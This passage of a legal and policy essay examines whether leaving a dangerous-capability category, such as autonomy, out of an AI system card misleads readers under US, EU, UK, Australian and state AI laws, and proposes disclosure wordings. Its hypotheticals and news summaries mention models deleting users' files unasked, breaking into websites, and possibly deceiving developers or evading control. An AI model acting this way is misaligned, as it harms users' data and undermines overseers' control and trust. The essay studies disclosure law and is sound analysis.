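This second reason is weaker for system cards. A developer with a published framework has already listed the categories it thinks matter, so it can hardly claim it never considered autonomy. The reason still applies to some extent if nobody at the company noticed that the section was missing.

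Selling a tractor did imply that it was reasonably safe, but the commissioners thought International Harvester's tractors met that standard. Customers had reported more than 90 incidents, but only twelve people were known to have been significantly burned, one of them fatally. Those injuries involved less than 0.001% of the tractors over more than forty years. A dissenting commissioner objected that the majority was counting injuries after the event, when the agency should have asked what risk buyers had faced. The majority replied that after so many years the accident rate was the best measure of that risk, and that for a product with no such record they would use the best indirect evidence available.

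A new AI model has no accident record, so its dangerous-capability tests would be an important part of that indirect evidence. If the developer didn't run them, the FTC would have trouble showing that the model posed a gross hazard, and the developer would benefit from its own failure to test.

The commissioners still found that International Harvester had broken the law, because its silence was unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by any benefits. The injuries were severe, and a driver who didn't know that fuel could spray out had good reason to open the cap, since too much pressure in the tank makes an engine sputter as if it were out of fuel. But the commissioners issued no order, because the company had stopped making petrol tractors and finally warned its customers.

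The FTC can call an omission unfair without deciding what it implied. An AI developer could also mention a missing test with almost no effort. But unfairness cases usually involve people who have already been hurt, although the FTC has accepted that an unwarranted risk to health or safety can be enough. The victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack also may not be the developer's customers, which makes the harm harder to fit into a law about injury to consumers.

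### A weight-loss drug without approval

Silence about a missing approval can be deceptive when a company also tells customers that its product is safe. *Simeon Management Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (1978), decided by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a chain of weight-loss clinics. Patients ate 500 calories a day and received daily injections of HCG, a prescription drug. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved HCG for some other uses, but had found no substantial evidence that it was safe or effective for treating obesity. The clinics' advertisements didn't mention the injections or the lack of approval.

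The FTC found that some consumers would reasonably believe the government controls how companies promote and use prescription drugs. Since the advertisements promised that the treatment was safe, effective and medically approved, readers could conclude that the FDA agreed. The court upheld this finding, while accepting that the belief came partly from outside the advertisements. It also held that the FTC didn't have to prove the treatment dangerous or useless, because the clinics had deceived consumers by what they failed to disclose.

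*Simeon* doesn't establish that silence alone implies official approval, because the clinics had said a good deal about safety. The court also applied a looser standard, requiring only that the advertisements *could* mislead people. Since 1983, the FTC has required that a practice be *likely* to mislead them.

An AI developer that calls a model "safe to release" is in a similar position to the clinics if customers think an official body has tested the model. Some customers probably do think so, by analogy with medicines and aircraft. But the FTC would need some basis for saying that customers believe this, and it has much less experience with public beliefs about AI than it had with beliefs about medicines.

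### What the customer needed to know

The court in *Simeon* said that an omission is deceptive only if the public believes something contrary to the omitted facts. Many readers of system cards don't meet this condition. The experiments on missing information suggest that many people don't notice a gap, and someone who has never thought about autonomy has no false belief about it.

Under Article 7 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005), a consumer may have a complaint about an omission without having to show that she drew any conclusion from the trader's silence. A trader breaks the rule by leaving out material information that the average consumer needs, in the context, to make an informed decision about a transaction. The omission must also be likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made.

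The directive also treats information as omitted if the trader hides it, words it obscurely or provides it too late. A worrying result on page 190 of a system card might therefore count as omitted. But courts must consider how much space the trader had and whether it made the information available elsewhere. Google could point out that the short card for Gemini 4 Argon came with a 217-page report. Any information that EU law requires in commercial communications automatically counts as material, so disclosure rules for AI could make an Article 7 claim easier.

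The UK kept a very similar test in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on unfair trading took effect in April 2025. The Act is stricter about an "invitation to purchase", roughly an offer that describes a product and gives its price. If the trader leaves out certain information, including the product's main characteristics, the offer is unfair even if the omission would not have changed anyone's decision. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

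The average consumer may not need the results of dangerous-capability tests. She probably needs to know about a model's autonomy if she plans to let it send emails and spend money on her behalf. She would learn very little about whether the model will do her tax return properly from a result on biological weapons, even though that result may matter far more to everybody else. Some consumers might refuse on principle to pay for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, but a court would have to find that the average consumer shares their view. Like securities law, consumer law is limited here because it protects people's decisions about what to buy.

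### What the customer could expect to hear

Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law forbids misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce. Courts treat silence as one of the circumstances that can make conduct misleading, and they consider whether people would expect the information to be disclosed.

In *Demagogue v Ramensky* (1992), the seller of an apartment on the Gold Coast didn't tell the buyers that the driveway would need a licence to cross public land. The Federal Court let the buyers out of the contract. It reasoned that silence can hardly suggest a fact doesn't exist unless people could reasonably expect to be told if it did. The reader of Release 2 relies on the same premise when she assumes the developer would have reported a concern about autonomy.

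How much someone can expect to be told depends on who they are. *Miller & Associates v BMW Australia Finance* (2010) concerned a loan that a broker had arranged to pay a client's insurance premium. The lender assumed that if the client stopped repaying the loan, it could have the policy cancelled and recover part of the premium. The policy couldn't be cancelled, but the broker hadn't mentioned this. Australia's High Court ruled for the broker. The lender was experienced in this kind of business and had documents that should have alerted it. The court thought that a company in commercial negotiations doesn't generally have to volunteer information to save an equally capable party from its own carelessness.

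The following table compares the standards.

| Law | When an omission breaks it | Meaning or need | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, deception | It is likely to give a reasonable consumer a false belief about something material | Meaning | Consumers, including some who buy for work |
| US, unfairness | It causes serious harm that consumers can't avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Neither, since it turns on harm | Consumers, including some who buy for work |
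| EU, Article 7 | The average consumer needed the information and might have decided differently | Need | People buying outside their trade or profession |
| UK, 2024 Act | As in the EU, with a stricter rule for offers that state a price | Need | People buying wholly or mainly outside their business |
| Australia, Section 18 | People could reasonably expect to hear of the fact, so silence suggests it doesn't exist | Meaning | Anyone misled in trade or commerce, including companies |

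### Who reads system cards

Most people who pay for a chatbot have never opened its system card. Developers write the cards mainly for researchers, officials and companies that want to build products on the model, and whether consumer law treats an omission as misleading often depends on the intended audience.

When a company directs a practice at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's perspective. *International Harvester* adds that the reasonable consumer is then a representative member of the group. This could help either side if a card is aimed at specialists, who are more likely than other readers to notice that autonomy is missing but also know how many innocent explanations there can be. A purchasing manager who knows that the developer has a framework, but not how loosely developers follow such frameworks, would be easier to mislead than a specialist or an ordinary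 subscriber.

The FTC can protect some business customers. The owners in *International Harvester* were mostly farmers who had bought their tractors for work, and the agency treated them as consumers without discussion.

The EU and UK rules on omissions, which are based on what information a consumer needs, don't protect a company that buys access to a model. Separate rules protect businesses from misleading advertising, but only if it deceives or is likely to deceive. A business customer who reads a system card therefore still has to argue about what the omission implied. The ordinary consumers whom the omission rules do protect are the least likely to read a card.

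A gap can still affect consumers who never see the card. If a developer advertises its model as "rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities" but has skipped one of its own categories, the advertisement may be a half-truth.

The developer might reply that the card is a scientific document and so falls outside consumer law. The FTC (2016) confined one of its policy statements to commercial speech, and said that it usually identifies such speech by factors from a 1988 case against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. The company had paid for an advertisement that discussed a scientific study of smoking and heart disease, and the FTC did not accept that discussing science put the advertisement beyond its reach. A system card looks commercial because it names a product, describes its properties and usually comes out on the day the product goes on sale. But the developer doesn't pay to place it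 in front of customers, and much of it would interest only researchers, so the argument could go either way.

### The four releases under consumer law

Suppose the developer in the four imaginary releases sells subscriptions in all these countries. Suppose also that its tests found that the model sometimes takes drastic actions nobody asked for, such as deleting a customer's files, and that the developer left this finding out of the system card.

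The missing card in Release 1 is probably a pure omission under US law. The FTC could argue instead that the developer implied the model was reasonably safe by selling it, but under the tractor case the behaviour would probably have to be fairly common. An Australian court would ask whether the developer had promised a card or always published one. In the EU and the UK, the customer has as good a claim under Release 1 as under Release 2, because she needed the information and couldn't find it anywhere.

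In Release 2, the FTC could compare the card to an abridged book. A developer whose framework has three categories, but who publishes sections on only two of them without comment, has arguably sold an abridgement as the complete text. The developer would answer that readers know what a complete book is, whereas system cards vary widely in what they cover. An Australian court would have to settle much the same dispute, looking closely at what the developer promised in its framework to publish and how it reported concerns in earlier cards. Under the European rules, the customer can avoid this dispute. She only needs to show that people who give a model access to their files need to know that the model might delete them.

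Release 3 resembles *Simeon*. The developer says that it assessed the model under its framework and judged it safe, so a reader will probably assume that its tests found no such problem. That statement could be fair if the developer had fixed the problem before release. Otherwise, the FTC could treat it as a half-truth. In the EU, the customer could also rely on Article 6 of the directive, which covers misleading statements, expressly including those about a product's test results.

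Release 4 says that the developer didn't test autonomy, which in this scenario is a lie and breaks every one of these laws.

The results change if the developer never ran the test. Release 4 is then true, and the developer is fairly safe as long as it puts the sentence where customers will see it. Release 3 is still misleading, because it implies that the developer tested every category. In Release 2, the developer omitted only the fact that it ran no test. A European court might doubt that the average consumer needs to know this, unless the developer markets the model as an assistant that can work unsupervised.

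### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC is now investigating AI developers under these rules. A senior FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026 to ABC News, whose *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes it as covering alleged unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies and potential harm to consumers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry also includes METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse safety incidents.

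On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which are a form of subpoena. Curi (2026) reported in Axios' *Scoop* that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Her account of the contents relies on one unnamed source. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for potential consumer protection violations, but it quotes no further details from the agency.

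The FTC then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company made its IPO filing public. Anthropic warned in the filing that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change the design of its models. Infobae reported that, as of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

The inquiry grew out of incidents in which models broke into websites and other systems. None of these accounts mentions system cards, but the inquiry may still concern the companies' safety claims. The FTC probably wants the marketing materials to compare them with other evidence, such as the documents on incidents and safeguards. It could also find out whether a developer ran a test and left the result out of its card, which outside readers usually can't. It is not publicly known whether the FTC has asked for such test results.

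On the same day that the FTC sent its demands, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their state consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks. Because the states allege misleading assurances as well as omissions, they don't have to argue that silence alone was deceptive.

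These lawsuits mostly concern risks to users themselves. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* lists emotional dependence, the reinforcement of delusions, dangerous medical advice, and instructions for self-harm and violence. Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models, which fall under one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, until the company has additional safeguards. OpenAI has defended its safety measures, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks.

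## Rules that require a developer to say what is missing

Under securities and consumer law, the argument over what an omission implied comes after something has gone wrong. A disclosure rule could prevent that argument by requiring the developer to write something about the omitted category. One sentence is often enough, but some common phrases leave readers almost as uncertain as silence does.

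### Four useful wordings

In Release 4, the developer states that it did not test autonomy. This rules out both the reassuring explanation for the gap, that tests found nothing worrying, and the suspicious one, that the developer hid a bad result. Other short statements address the other common explanations for a gap.

| Wording | What the reader can rule out | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
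| Not tested | That the developer has a result, good or bad | Why it ran no test, and what one would have shown |
| Tested, below threshold | That nobody looked | How close the model came, and how good the test was |
| Tested, inconclusive | That the test settled the matter | Whether the developer is applying the stronger safeguards anyway |
| Withheld | That the developer forgot the category or never tested it | The result, and whether anyone independent has seen it |

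In the worked example, "not tested" normally leaves the reader's estimate of the chance of a concern at 20%. "Tested, below threshold" lowers it to about 7%, even if tests miss 30% of real concerns. Developers would then clear 42 of the 140 dangerous models they tested and all 560 harmless ones, so 42 of the 602 cleared models would be dangerous.

"Tested, inconclusive" should probably worry a reader more than "not tested", because a model far below a capability threshold seldom produces an ambiguous result unless the test is poor. "Withheld" is hard to interpret unless the reader also knows the developer's rule for withholding information.

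A good entry first states whether the developer ran a test, because some phrases that look like explicit negative statements leave this unclear. "No concerns identified" is literally true when nobody looked for any. "Not applicable" could mean that the model can't do the task, or that the developer decided the test wasn't worth running.

### What other fields require

The federal Hazard Communication Standard requires American chemical companies to supply a safety data sheet with each hazardous chemical they sell. The sheet has sixteen standard sections on topics such as fire, toxicity and first aid. If a company finds no relevant information for a subheading, it must mark the subheading to show this. The standard doesn't require the company to test the chemical. The company may keep an ingredient's identity secret, but it must state on the sheet that it is withholding the identity as a trade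 secret, and must reveal it to a doctor who needs to know in an emergency.

Such a rule for system cards would make the developer of Release 2 write something under "autonomy" even if it had never run a test. The chemical rule's weakness is that "no information found" can mean either that someone searched thoroughly or that no research exists.

The SEC's Rule 12b-13 takes a similar approach to annual reports and other filings under the Securities Exchange Act. If an item on the form doesn't apply to a company, or the answer is negative, the company must say so unless the form provides otherwise. Part II of the quarterly report, Form 10-Q, lets a company leave out any item for which the answer is negative, such as defaults on its debt. Investors can therefore read an omitted item as a negative answer, which makes this exception reporting by law. Exception reporting would suit system cards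 less well, since a developer could have nothing adverse to report because it never looked.

The 2022 version of CONSORT Harms, a guideline for reporting side effects in clinical trials, asks authors to report zero events if they observed no harms. It also asks them to explain why they left out any outcome and say where readers can find the data. Authors should also describe how they collected information about harms, because "no side effects" means little if the researchers waited for patients to complain. CONSORT is not law, but many journals ask authors to follow it.

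### Whether silence breaks the AI rules

Three American states and the European Union now regulate how developers of the largest models report on severe risks. None has a general rule like the one for chemicals. Whether omitting a category breaks these rules depends mostly on whether the developer tested for it.

| Rule | Tested, but result left out of the public card | Never tested |
|---|---|---|
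| California, SB 53 | Breach, unless the developer makes a permitted redaction | Breach if its framework promised the test |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | Probably as in California | Probably as in California, once the framework rules apply |
| EU AI Act | No breach | Breach if the category is a systemic risk the developer had to evaluate |
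| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Breach only if the public summary needed the result | Usually a breach for four named risks |

#### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as the report.

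SB 53 requires the developer's report to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted "pursuant to" its framework, and their results. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Autonomy is relevant to the last two. But the act has no checklist for the report, so the developer's own framework largely determines what the report must include.

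Suppose Release 2 comes from a large developer whose framework firmly commits it to assessing every model's autonomy as a source of catastrophic risk. Its silence on autonomy then points to a breach, though a reader can't tell whether the developer ran the test and failed to summarise the result as required, or skipped the test and broke its separate duty to comply with its framework.

The developer could escape this dilemma in several ways. Its framework might say only that it "may" test for autonomy. The developer might also argue that the release isn't a substantially modified model, since SB 53 lets developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide this. That would matter in a case like GPT-5.4 Pro, which the company appears to regard as an existing model with more computation. Or the developer may redact the result to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national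 security. It must then keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the redaction and the reason for it. That description is the closest SB 53 comes to requiring an explicit negative statement.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its framework. It doesn't mention omissions, so a court would probably treat Release 2 much as it would under securities law. Release 3 is riskier for a developer that skipped the autonomy assessment, because "we assessed the model under our framework" is a statement about compliance. A developer has a defence if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

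Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its public offering, so the publicity would probably hurt the company more than the penalty.

#### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

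OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods, and it believed this model lacked that autonomy. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

The accusation concerned missing safeguards, so it doesn't show how the attorney general would treat a missing category. Autonomy wasn't one of OpenAI's tracked categories, but on OpenAI's reading, its evidence about autonomy determined which safeguards the model needed. If the card had omitted autonomy, outsiders couldn't have checked that decision. The dispute also shows that a framework is hard to enforce when the company that wrote it can say it was badly worded.

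#### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act would have forbidden large developers from knowingly making misleading "statements or omissions" in their safety documents, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. But the final text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbids only a "materially false or misleading statement". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 27 March.

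A developer could cite this change in court, since the Supreme Court relied on a similar difference in wording in *Macquarie*. But the legislators may only have wanted to match California's law, which has almost identical wording. They also dropped the word "knowingly", so a careless half-truth could now break the law unless the developer acted reasonably and in good faith.

New York's law imposes the same duty to summarise assessments and results as California's. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use this power to require an entry for every category in a developer's framework without a new act.

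Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises it as requiring transparency reports before deployment and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) considers the three state laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires independent third-party audits. Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the framework and audit provisions take effect later, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the audit requirement to January 2028. An auditor with access to a developer's records could find out whether a test missing from the card took place, which readers of the card can't do.

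#### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them and reduce the risks. It presumes such risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations. The developer must document its evaluation results and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request, but it doesn't have to publish them. Leaving a category out of a public card therefore doesn't breach the act if the developer ran the evaluation and kept the records.

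Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code requires signatories to address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the AI Office a confidential report on each model. They publish a summary only to the extent that the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive details. A company could therefore omit autonomy from its system card and argue that the public didn't need the information.

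The Code's fixed list makes it harder for a company to avoid a subject by rewriting its framework. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion under its framework, but as a signatory it should still assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office. Its public silence is therefore weak evidence that it has no findings.

### STREAM

None of these laws specifies in detail how a developer should describe a test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for doing so, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capability and includes a three-page template.

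It asks a developer to report on six subjects:

1. **The threat.** Which capability and threat the test concerns, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer.
2. **The test.** How many questions it has, how the developer scored them, and who or what did the grading.
3. **The model.** Which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how the testers drew out its best performance.
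4. **The scores.** Averages or maximums, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
5. **The comparison.** How human experts did, and how the developer recruited them.
6. **The conclusion.** What the results imply about risk, what would have changed that conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

Some criteria call for developers to state explicitly what is missing. For example, a developer with no human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be suitable or feasible and offer another comparison. Such an explanation would have made the missing expert scores in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report much easier to notice.

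STREAM covers only tests that the developer has run and chosen to report, so a developer could follow it perfectly for biology and never mention autonomy. McCaslin and colleagues think extending the standard to cybersecurity and AI self-improvement would be fairly easy, but a rule about omitted categories would still have to come first, with a list of the categories that need an entry.

### Two notes in one system card

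OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains a good example of how to announce a change in categories. Under a table of results on disallowed content, OpenAI explains that it merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the underlying test.

Without the two-sentence note, a reader comparing this card with an earlier one would have found two categories missing and might have wondered whether the model had done badly on harassment. The note concerns ordinary content rules rather than dangerous capabilities, but OpenAI could use the same format when it drops or merges a tracked category.

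The card also contains a real "not tested" entry, in the section on AI self-improvement. OpenAI writes that it did not run the capability evaluations because GPT-5.5 Instant is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence. It considers Instant below High. The reasoning seems sound, since GPT-5.5 Thinking had not reached High either.

Eight pages earlier, however, OpenAI writes that "evaluations of final checkpoints" show that the model has no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model, so most readers would take this to mean that OpenAI ran the tests. The simplest explanation is that somebody reused a sentence from an earlier card, though OpenAI may have meant evaluations of some other kind. It seems unlikely that OpenAI was hiding a bad result, because it reports one elsewhere in the card. The model's training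 alone prevented a violation in only 48% of the hardest synthetic biology cases, though adding automated monitors raised this to 92%.

### Objections to requiring an entry

The contradiction in that card supports the complaint that mandatory statements become boilerplate. Once staff have approved a sentence, they can paste it into every card, and readers stop paying attention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". Requiring a reason specific to the model would help. It would also help that stale boilerplate can be false. If a developer pastes "we tested autonomy" into the card for an untested model, the attorney general can challenge that statement, but could not do the same with a blank page.

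Requiring developers to list what they didn't test would be less burdensome than it first appears. No developer could list every untested risk, but a rule could limit the list to the categories in the developer's framework, those named in the law, and those it reported in its previous card. For most companies, that would mean fewer than ten entries, many of them a sentence long.

Detailed forms are more of a burden. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluation Cards* that developers have not widely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. They collected about 100,000 published AI test results, and 96.5% of the entries they checked lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. This is a reason to collect technical details automatically where possible, and to doubt that developers will report omissions consistently if nobody requires it.

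Hazardous details need more care, because an entry such as "withheld because the model produced a working protocol" would direct attackers to the right model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body so that readers know somebody competent has seen the result. Developers would also need to withhold the same kinds of detail about harmless models, or the notice would give the result away. In rare cases, a regulator might have to permit a delay until safeguards are ready.

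The most serious difficulty is that developers could shorten their frameworks. If every category listed in a framework requires an entry in the card, perhaps an embarrassing one, a company has a reason to list fewer. California and New York make large developers publish any material change to a framework within 30 days, with a justification, but someone who reads only the next card could still miss the change. A better rule would require developers to keep a deleted category in the card for a year or two and state when and why they removed it. A legal minimum, like the four risks in the EU Code, would also limit how much a company could delete.

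A rule requiring every company to make the same disclosures would also help candid developers, who may otherwise lose customers to companies that say nothing.

These rules do not prevent a developer from writing something false. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings, and they want auditors to have secure access to internal records. Outside testers need time as well as access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two external groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that reports an outside test should therefore say how long the testers had and what they could examine.

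### An entry for Release 4

The developer of Release 4 says only that it did not test autonomy. Here is a fuller entry that it could have written, with invented details:

> We did not run the autonomy tests in our framework on this model or any earlier version of it. Our test environment failed two weeks before release, and we decided not to wait for repairs. We therefore don't know whether the model reaches our autonomy threshold, and we can't tell from our previous model's results because we trained this one on much longer tasks. Staff who used the model before release reported two cases in which it deleted files without being asked, but nobody searched for such cases systematically. Until we have a result, we are applying the safeguards that our framework requires above the threshold. We will publish the outcome in this card by 1 March, even if it is inconclusive.

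The sentence about deleted files matters most for the developer's honesty. Without it, "not tested" would be true but could still mislead readers, who would assume the company had no evidence either way. The sentence about the previous model stops readers from relying on an old result instead. The promised date lets them treat continued silence after 1 March as a new and more suspicious omission.

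A lawyer might still advise against publishing the entry. If the framework required the test, the developer would be admitting a violation of SB 53 that the attorney general would otherwise have to discover. California's penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so the attorney general could ask for much less when a company promptly discloses a missed test and applies the safeguards anyway. Without such leniency, a transparency law would give developers a reason to omit the entry.
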